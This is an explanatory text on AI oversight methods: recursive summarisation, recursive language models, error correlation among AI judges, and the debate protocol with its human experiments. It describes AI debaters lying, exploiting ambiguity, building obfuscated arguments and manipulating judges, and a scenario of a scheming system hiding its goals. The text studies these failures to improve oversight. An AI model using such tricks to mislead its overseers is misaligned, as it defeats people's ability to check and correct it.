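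Summaries of whole books scored lower than any of the smaller summaries that went into them. Errors accumulated from one level to the next, and they were hard to catch because raters were told to compare each summary only with the text directly below it. At every level but the lowest, that text consisted of other summaries. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that it was a marriage proposal. A rater at the next level could approve a summary that repeated the mistake and still be following instructions, because the summary matched its input. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let raters consult the book, but the models of the time could take in too little text at once.

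Passage summaries leave out some important information. A detail in a mystery may become important only at the end, and love or resentment may build up through moments that are each too minor for a chapter summary to keep. More training at the higher levels didn't solve this. Models trained on the whole tree did about as well as models trained only on the opening section of each book, and the last and most heavily trained model did worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for the decline, but they noticed that raters agreed with each other less when they worked from less coherent summaries.

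A small side experiment suggests that part of the trouble was that the lower levels had no information about what the top level would need. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and films and added each one to the instructions at every level of the tree. By their own judgment, 29 of the resulting texts correctly answered the question, compared with 10 of the ordinary summaries. This method required running the whole tree again for each question, and it gave up some of the independence that makes splitting attractive, because every subtask now depended on the overall question.

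### Language models that call themselves

GPT-3 could read about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and needed a program to divide its work. By 2025, models could divide the work themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that stores a long input in a programming environment instead of showing it to the model directly. The model writes code that inspects the input, cuts it up and sends the pieces to other model calls, which may split their pieces further.

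On questions that required comparing almost every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself, 58 with one level of calls and 76 with three. More levels didn't always help. On a related test, Qwen3-Coder, a model specialised in programming, scored 48 with one level, 26 with two and 32 with three. Zhang and colleagues blame the drop on the model's frequent syntax errors, which spread to the lower levels once the calls there had to write code too.

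They also measured how much performance depends on splitting the problem well. They tested the newer GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made of interlocking subproblems. They ran it alone, with one level of recursive calls, and with recursive calls plus written hints about how to split the problem.

| Percentage solved | Alone | With recursion | With recursion and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
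| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, GPT-5.2 lost most of its accuracy when it used recursion without hints, and adding hints raised its accuracy above the original level. Knowing how to split a problem is apparently a separate skill from solving the parts, and in these two subjects the model needed someone else to show it how to split the problems.

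Christiano and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to imitate the way a person splits questions. Zhang and colleagues come close to testing this, but their small model, Qwen3-8B, imitated a larger model instead of a person. Training on 1,000 recorded runs from unrelated tasks improved its performance on the test tasks by a median of 28%.

Two papers from 2026 make the idea more formal. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* defines a model that calls itself, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* studies how such models learn. Each call opens a fresh context, solves its subproblem there and returns only the answer. The caller doesn't receive the intermediate steps, much as OpenAI's raters had the summaries but not the book.

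The results in *Recursive Language Models* are good evidence that models can do more when they split questions into parts. However, its benchmarks have answer keys, and no person takes part in solving them. When a question has no answer key, whether to trust the combined answer depends on what happens to errors made in answering the parts.

### How errors build up

Suppose that a question splits into two parts, each part splits into two more, and so on for six levels. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 steps. Suppose also that the final answer is right only if every step is, and that each person makes a mistake 1% of the time, independently of everyone else. The chance that the whole tree is right is

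0.99^127 ≈ 28%

Voting seems to fix this cheaply. If three people do each step and the majority wins, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them do. Counting any such majority as wrong, that happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

and the chance that all 127 steps are right rises to about 96%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A new call to a small language model chose each move, given the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all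 the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, then a vote with a required lead of k is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves. The system completed the puzzle without error.

The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a model can carry out a plan over a million steps, not whether it can find one. Even on these small, uniform tasks, errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. With lenient settings this happened much more often, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which often meant the model had become confused.

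Shared errors can undo most of the gain from voting. Suppose that, in the tree of 127 steps, some of each person's mistakes come from questions that mislead everyone in the same way, and the rest are independent. The table shows the chance that the whole tree is right.

| Share of mistakes that everybody makes together | One person per step | Three people voting | Any number of people voting |
|---|---|---|---|
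| None | 28% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| A tenth | 28% | 85% | at most 88% |
| Half | 28% | 52% | at most 53% |
| All | 28% | 28% | 28% |

Each person is right 99% of the time in every row, so you can't tell which row applies by testing people one at a time. Once half the mistakes are shared, adding more than three voters barely helps.

For AI models, shared errors are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was unanimously wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

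k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, this comes to 2.18. As k grows the formula approaches 1/r, so no panel with this correlation, however large, could be worth even 2.6 votes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% versus 90.5%). At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated. An amplification tree would be especially prone to shared errors because its helpers are copies of one model.

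People also share errors. Most of the steps in Ought's experiment got an average estimate above 50%, including steps whose conclusions were false. Averaging over more judges of the same sort would only have made those wrong answers more stable. Ought's best rule effectively let the most sceptical judge decide, which counteracts a general leaning towards "yes" but also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

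### Thinking that nobody can pass on

So far, people could write down every part of the work and give it to somebody else. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, doubts that people can do this with all of their thinking. He said so in an online discussion with the AI researcher David Krueger, who had proposed judging amplification, debate and similar methods by whether they quickly reach the decisions a person would reach with unlimited time to deliberate.

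Dai imagined that a person's brain contains a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. She can't inspect the procedure or a secret value S that it uses. All she can do is give it an input and observe what comes out, and each use also changes S:

(new S, output) = hash(S, input)

Now suppose somebody asks her for the output after a thousand rounds, starting from a given input. With enough time, she can run all thousand and report the result, but she can't divide the work. A helper who took over from her after round 500 would need the current value of S, which she doesn't know and can't write down, whereas a helper in the permutation task needed only the item reached so far. Nor could anyone train a model to replace the hash, because a good hash function has no pattern that a model could learn from examples. In Dai's analogy,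 the hash stands for philosophical deliberation, and S for whatever in the brain affects that deliberation and changes with it but is hidden from introspection.

Krueger conceded that splitting might fail on some problems if time was limited. But he pointed out that in most of these schemes the person is like a chief executive with AI advisers. She can ignore them and decide herself, so given the same time she should do at least as well as she would alone.

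This reply protects the person's own decision but gives up the speed that the helpers were meant to provide. Krueger had wanted decisions in seconds that would otherwise take billions of years, and a person who ignores her helpers thinks no faster than before. The reply also doesn't cover the model that amplification trains to predict her answers, because that model has no access to her hash. And she has to recognise when the advice is bad. Krueger imagined two copies of himself, one with AI helpers and one without, who reached different decisions, and said he was more ready to trust the copy without helpers.

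A hash function is the worst case because it is designed to be hard to predict. Models already predict many human judgments without access to the thinking behind them, so Dai's objection applies only to the part of deliberation that people can't describe and models can't predict. Nobody knows how large that part is, though it could be small for transit planning and large for ethics.

### Evidence that shares an assumption

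Even when people can write everything down and judge each part well, they may combine the parts badly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026) that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine correlated evidence. All four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the original debate proposal.

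Bowkis and colleagues consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Somebody then has to combine a large body of results into one probability that the new system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. They call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task because it has no clear criteria for a good answer and human judgment about it is systematically flawed.

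In their example, an AI agent has written ten papers, each with some evidence that the next system isn't scheming. Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand and each paper, taken alone, makes "not scheming" twice as likely relative to "scheming". If the papers are independent, the odds double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is still a 20% chance that this theory is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless as evidence. Then the chance of scheming is

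0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

or about a hundred times higher. No individual paper needs to contain a mistake for the first figure to be badly wrong.

Protocols that split tasks usually assume that a person can judge each part correctly and that the parts combine as simply as the steps of a deduction. Bowkis and colleagues doubt both assumptions for alignment research. For example, one part might be to judge how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts would disagree about that too. They write that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in this field.

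Combining the parts is difficult because dependencies can be hard to see. Suppose two coins are tossed, and consider three facts: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another in the same way, with no correlation between any pair. Having an agent select a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the whole result would then depend on which papers the agent chose.

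The argument is theoretical, and it doesn't show that amplification could never handle such evidence. The person at the top of the tree could ask which assumptions the ten papers share, but she would have to think of asking, and the answer would come from copies of a model that may rely on the same theory. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which non-experts work on questions that experts can already answer, with evidence that is correlated in complicated ways. Researchers would compare how much different protocols improve the non-experts' answers.

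## The debate game as first proposed (2018)

In amplification, a mistake can survive because the person never asks the question that would expose it. Debate rewards a second AI system for finding that question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), after coming across it while trying to understand amplification better.

### The rules

The simplest version has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and a human judge.

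1. Both debaters see a question. It might be "Should we interview Eve?", with Eve's résumé attached.
2. Each debater gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains exactly what the other loses, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

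The judge follows an instruction in plain language, such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend one it expects to lose with. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest. But nobody has a definition of honesty to base such a reward on, and the two could collude on lies that sounded consistent. A zero-sum game gives each debater a reason to expose the other's lies.

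One network can play both sides, which keeps the debaters about equally strong. After training, people can ask the system a question and take its opening answer without running a debate. The system has learned to choose that answer as if a debate might follow.

Human judges couldn't decide every debate in training, so a second model would learn to predict their verdicts, much as a reward model does in RLHF. If 73% of judges would side with Alice, she has a 73% chance of winning, and she maximises that chance. Unlike in RLHF, nobody has to pick a β to convert the percentage into a hidden value. But Alice gets the same reward whether she persuaded those judges with the truth or misled them.

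The method therefore rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (where neither could do better by changing strategy alone). They also hope that training can get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting system will be about as capable as one trained without safety measures.

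### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks.

The debate ends when one debater resigns because it expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge feels sure, since the judge may have felt sure after every one of these statements.

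A full comparison would cover much more, such as Bali's beaches, Alaska's mild summers and the case for Hawaii. The possible arguments form a tree, in which every statement branches into all the replies to it. If each statement had ten sensible replies, there would be a million possible sequences of six replies. The judge reads only one sequence. One can be enough because each debater picks its strongest reply at every point, and if the strongest reply fails, the weaker ones would have failed too.

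The board game Go works the same way. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move was good, because that depends on all the ways the game could continue. But the amateur can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score, and the result is evidence of whether the move was good. In a debate, the human judge takes the place of the scoring rules.

A debater who switches arguments loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule would be strange between people, who are supposed to learn from each other as they talk, but Irving and colleagues have in mind debaters at the end of training, who already use the best arguments available. Such debaters wouldn't have the exchange above. If expedited passports make Bali the better choice, Alice would have foreseen Bob's reply and opened with Bali.

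### From P to PSPACE

To estimate which problems a judge could solve with this kind of help, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a program, H, that reads the debate and answers yes or no. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by the resources needed to solve them, and P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve alone.

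NP is the class of problems for which such a program can check a proposed solution. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is easy for a computer. Nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every possible group.

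Now suppose Alice claims that the largest such group on Facebook has 300 members. Showing a group of 300 doesn't prove her claim, because there could be a group of 301. But if Bob answers with a larger group, H can check that too. In the table, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

| What H sees besides the question q | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H(q) | P |
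| One statement | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number of statements, n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP |
| A number of statements that grows polynomially with the question | The same, with more statements | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues compare P to supervised learning, where people supply the answers, and NP to reinforcement learning, where people judge what a single system produces. Each further statement moves debate up the polynomial hierarchy. The whole hierarchy is contained in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

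The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The short proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a formula like those in the table, with ∃ and ∀ alternating in front of something H can check. Alice makes the ∃ choices and Bob makes the ∀ choices, so Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true.

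To see why such a formula exists, take a program that uses 100 bits of memory. It can go through as many as 2^100 states, about 10^30, so no judge could follow the whole run. Alice claims that the program outputs "yes", and she states what the memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of the run contains a false step. Bob picks a half, and Alice states the contents at its midpoint. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

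In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) trace the mathematics behind the proposal to 1981 research on "alternating Turing machines". Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ, so in principle the judge might be able to do without the debaters, though hardly anyone expects this. Fortnow firmly believes that even P and NP differ, but he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he explains that Anthropic's recent proof of an algebraic counterpart doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.

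### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many primes there are below some limit. Suppose Alice says there are 12 primes from 0 to 31, when there are 11. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts have to add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a half to challenge, and Alice splits it again.

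| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 11 | 6 in 0–15, 6 in 16–31 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 5 | 3 in 16–23, 3 in 24–31 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 24–27, 2 in 28–31 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 24–25, 1 in 26–27 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 26, 1 for 27 | 27 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 27 is prime. The judge sees that 27 is 3 × 9, so Bob wins. The judge only had to do some addition and test whether one number is prime, and didn't need the column of true counts. If Alice had said 11 and given true counts throughout, Bob would have ended at a number she was right about, whichever halves he challenged.

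Doubling the range adds only one round. For numbers of up to 200 bits, the debate takes 200 rounds, whereas the best algorithm Irving and colleagues knew of needs roughly 2^100 steps. The same method can count any collection whose members the judge can check one at a time. It therefore applies to many problems, since every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to counting the solutions of NP problems, according to Computational Complexity.

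The judge may not even have to check all the addition, since Bob could point to an incorrect sum. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows more generally that if debate can decide a problem, it can do so with a judge who reads only about log n places in the transcript, where n is the length of the question.

### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues assume that the judge is limited but makes no errors, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The prime-counting game shows how much debate depends on these assumptions.

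If Bob couldn't count primes and picked halves at random, he would reach 27 in the game above with probability 1/32, because exactly one of the two halves was wrong each time. With 64 rounds, his chance would be about one in 18 quintillion. Bob has to know where the error is, and for large numbers this requires an enormous computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong, and later protocols relax it.

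Now suppose that Bob is perfect but the judge mistakenly believes 27 is prime. Alice can claim 12 primes, put the extra one at 27 and give true counts everywhere else. Bob then has nothing to challenge except 27, where the judge sides with Alice. An honest Alice who said 11 would lose as soon as Bob steered the debate to 27. This judge is right about 31 of the 32 numbers, but with perfect play the wrong total wins every time. Asking more judges who share the mistake wouldn't help.

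Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They still take the theorem as reason to hope that a system can learn more than its judge can check directly. The theorem supports this for an ideal judge, but it doesn't show how close to ideal a human judge has to be.

### Digits from a few pixels

The paper's one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. The judge was a neural network that the researchers had trained beforehand to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels, so the experiment could not show how people judge arguments.

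The researchers made one debater honest and the other a liar. In the main version, each named a digit at the start, then they took turns revealing pixels. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge scored higher. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), illustrates the game with an image of a 5. The liar claims it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which both digits share. The honest debater reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

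| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins if the liar can change its claim | Honest wins if the liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the gain comes from making the liar commit to a digit in advance, because a liar who could wait would adapt its claim to whatever the pixels resembled. In the prime-counting game, Alice's counts commit her in the same way.

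Moving second was also an advantage. With six pixels, the honest debater won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

The honest debater did well even though the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie worked. OpenAI's explanation is that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. This may not carry over to debates in language, because statements, unlike pixels, can be false. The published results also compare debate only with randomly chosen pixels, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from having an opponent and how much came from having someone who sees the image choose the pixels.

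The judge's errors were scattered over many digits when it saw random pixels, but in debates they were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the rules kept an honest debater from correcting the judge by revealing a black spot where an 8 would have had ink.

The debaters chose each pixel by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations with full access to the judge, rather than by learning to debate. This search approximates perfect play, so it gives little evidence of what training would produce. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a researcher named Kovařík trained an image classifier using debate in 2019. Irving and colleagues had informally tried a game with human debaters, but they regarded debate in ordinary language as only a proposal.

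### Debate and amplification

Computer scientists can define PSPACE through games with polynomially many moves or through recursion to polynomial depth. Debate corresponds to the games and amplification to the recursion, so in theory the two methods can solve the same problems.

To compare amplification and debate in practice, Irving and colleagues divide the person's work in amplification between a questioner, who thinks of subquestions, and a checker, who combines the replies into an answer. The checker does roughly what the judge does in a debate. The questioner corresponds to the opposing debater, but a model in the questioner's role learns by supervised learning to ask what a person would ask, whereas a debater learns by trying to beat its opponent.

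Amplification therefore relies on the assumption that lying is harder than *questioning* a lie when people ask the questions and judge the replies, whereas debate relies on its being harder than *arguing against* a lie when a person judges. The person's job is easier in debate, because they have to recognise a good objection but not think of it. In the transit example, a debater whose design is cheaper to maintain has a strong incentive to mention maintenance, even if the person would never have asked about it.

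An opponent can also make the process much shorter. Amplification needs a tree ten levels deep to find the best of 1,024 vacation spots by comparing them in pairs, but a debate needs only two statements. Alice names a place, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. A debater can also go straight to a flaw deep in an argument that a system trained on a sample of subquestions might never come across.

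Amplification gets more information from each example than debate does. In the permutation task, one short transcript gave the model that imitates the person four moves to predict. A debate yields a single result, and the debaters must learn by trial and error which statements helped. Irving and colleagues considered having the judge score each pair of statements separately, but this could be much harder for the judge, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes.

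None of these differences is fixed. Amplification could train its questioner adversarially to help the checker find inconsistencies, which would remove debate's advantage in depth. Debaters could also learn from statements that people write for them. Irving and colleagues conclude that the two methods are similar enough to borrow from each other.

### Reasons for pessimism

Irving and colleagues discuss at length how debate could fail. The most basic problem is that judges may believe whatever they want to hear. People tend to judge an argument by whether it fits what they already believe rather than by its logic, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob's reply may depend on facts that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or giving more weight to the better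 ones, identified by comparing them with the majority or by testing them separately.

Judges may also fail to understand the debate. Suppose the question is whether a proof thousands of pages long is correct, and Alice says the first mistake is on page 1729. The debaters could narrow their disagreement to one logical step, which a judge might be able to check without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling. They ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a flaw the opponent doesn't point out.

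A debate follows a single line of argument, but many conclusions rest on several pieces of weak evidence. Alice could summarise the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition, as the prime counts do. For anything more complicated, such as the ten safety papers that rely on the same theory, it is unclear whether the right side would win. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if Alice overstated her confidence in it. But even if Alice is careful, she will overstate some points, and Bob can choose to attack one of those.

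Random events cause another problem. If Alice claims that 20 tosses of a fair coin all came up heads, Bob can't show that any single toss was impossible, even though such a run happens only about once in a million tries. In a long simulation with random events, a dishonest debater could choose outcomes so that every step looked plausible even though the result was very unlikely. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural debate protocol for such cases.

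Training could also go in cycles. Two debaters might both learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a version that has started lying again. Training on a mix of older and newer opponents sometimes prevents this. Even if perfect play is honest, real systems will only come near it, and Irving and colleagues say their hope that such systems will still be honest is "far from a solid argument". Debate could also be too demanding, because a model may need extra capacity to argue well, on top of what it needs to know the answer. Developers might then prefer a less demanding but less safe method.

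Irving and colleagues admit that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, because a strong enough system might manipulate the judge. They propose keeping statements short, so that manipulation would take several statements and Bob would have time to warn the judge. This defence works only if Bob notices the attempt and the judge listens to him.

When a question is too hard, the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. In the vacation debate, Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to show that one has an advantage the other can't offset. Debate becomes useless if judges accept this answer too easily, but debaters will have to bluff if judges accept it too rarely. Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance an acceptable failure, while successful lies could be disastrous. To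 learn which failure to expect, they proposed debates between human experts who have more time, information or training than the judge.

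## Debates between people, and arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2019, no AI system could debate in ordinary language well enough to test a human judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell therefore proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Such an experiment needs no machine learning. It isolates the part of the method that depends on people by testing whether the honest debater wins for a given kind of question and a given judge.

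The debaters have to be good at the game, though. If the liars in an experiment are beginners, their losses are weak evidence of how debate would work with a trained AI system that may have no trouble lying. Irving and Askell worried most about experiments making debate look safer than it is.

They listed nine criteria for a good test. Somebody has to know the right answer, the wrong answer has to be plausible, and the debaters have to know more than the judge. A complete proof should be too long for the debate, because otherwise the honest debater could just write it out. The judge must be able to check something, since two people who saw a coin land can't usefully debate the result before a judge who didn't. The liar's voice or hesitation shouldn't reveal the lie, because an AI system might have no such tells. Researchers also need enough questions and participants for statistical analysis.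 Ideally, the questions would touch on known human biases and resemble the ones people will put to AI systems. No single experiment was likely to meet all nine criteria.

An image game that Irving and Askell had built met most of them. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. They can say anything and draw rectangles on the picture, and at the end each reveals one pixel. In a sample game, the honest debater marks a dog's long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed one. The honest debater replies that part of the cat's head would then have to be where there is only brick. The liar says that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater answers that there would then be an edge where the bricks begin, but the marked rectangle is all one colour. The liar resigns. Each reply commits the liar to a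 claim about a smaller part of the picture, until one pixel would be enough to expose the lie.

Honest players won most of the informal games. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is easy for someone describing a picture and hard for someone inventing one. A lying AI might be able to invent details just as easily, so Irving and Askell didn't take the wins as evidence about AI.

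Whether debate helps may depend on the judge. One judge might set a prejudice aside once an honest debater points it out, while another might welcome any argument that supports the prejudice, and debaters trained to win would supply more of them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves judges' decisions above some threshold of ability and worsens them below it, though they called this only an intuition. The region in between could be wide, and even strong judges might fall short on some questions. Nobody knew whether most people were above or below the threshold.

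One proposed experiment would test how debate affects a prejudiced judge, building on a study that sent about 5,000 résumés to employers. In that study, otherwise identical applications got different response rates depending on whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. In a debate of a few steps, someone would have to state the case against a candidate, and some judges might see an argument based on the name as plainly racist. Researchers could run this test without knowing whom the employer should hire, because most people agree that the name shouldn't matter.

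Irving and Askell also tried a few debates between experts at OpenAI. One was about whether two complexity classes, P and BPP, are probably equal. BPP resembles P, except that its programs may use random numbers and may occasionally be wrong. The layperson who judged the debate as it happened had misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake, which would have been easy to do.

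The next debate, in which the judge could ask questions throughout, was about how fast a quantum computer can find inputs that make a logical circuit output "true". The liar claimed that a known algorithm needs only about N² steps for N inputs, and sketched how it worked. After several detours, the honest debater quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1, and showed that the liar's numbers didn't. The judge and several people who only read the transcript all identified the honest debater. Two debates prove little, but the first shows that an honest debater can lose by not knowing what the judge has misunderstood, a possibility the 2018 theory left out.

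### Icebergs and air bubbles

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. It wanted lying to be at a clear, systematic disadvantage, so a small statistical edge for honesty wouldn't have been enough.

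At first the debaters simply exchanged messages. This didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones. They also did well by framing the problem misleadingly and then making only true statements within that frame.

The team replaced free conversation with rounds. In each round, each debater made two to four claims to support their position and objected to the other's claims. If a debater disputed an objection, the next round could be about that objection alone, and this could continue until the dispute was small enough for the judge to decide. Whoever won the last round won the debate. The judge was to assume that one of the debaters was completely honest, so anything both of them accepted counted as true.

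Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity more useful to liars. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't cause a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but there is no increase. The liar could use whichever meaning suited the step being challenged. Explaining the trick took more words than the rules allowed and more attention than judges could give.

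The team's solution was cross-examination. The honest debater can question a copy of the liar as it was when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which step was attacked later, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spill. If it says "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If several copies disagree, the judge sees the contradiction. People can't be copied, so in human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds could answer instead. For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is probably much larger.

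Other rules had to change as well. Suppose the honest debater says that a claim is 98% likely and the liar says 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time, the liar's figure looks better. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), report switching to a scoring rule under which debaters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. They also screened the judges, because many recruited online were inattentive or reasoned poorly. They wanted people who could follow an argument but didn't already know the answer, so a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question incorrectly.

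### A fault that neither side can find

All of these rules assume that the honest debater knows which step to attack. Elizabeth Barnes found a case where this assumption failed while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that the water would squirt farther from one pipe. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

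Barnes and Christiano later found that a dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, but neither can find it.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and one is faulty. A critic who has to pick a step at random finds the fault 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees a sound step, as they would if the argument were honest. The table shows what happens if the critic picks several different steps. The last column is for a judge who initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one fault.

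| Steps checked | Chance of finding the fault | Judge's confidence in the argument if every check passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 90 | 90% | 91% |

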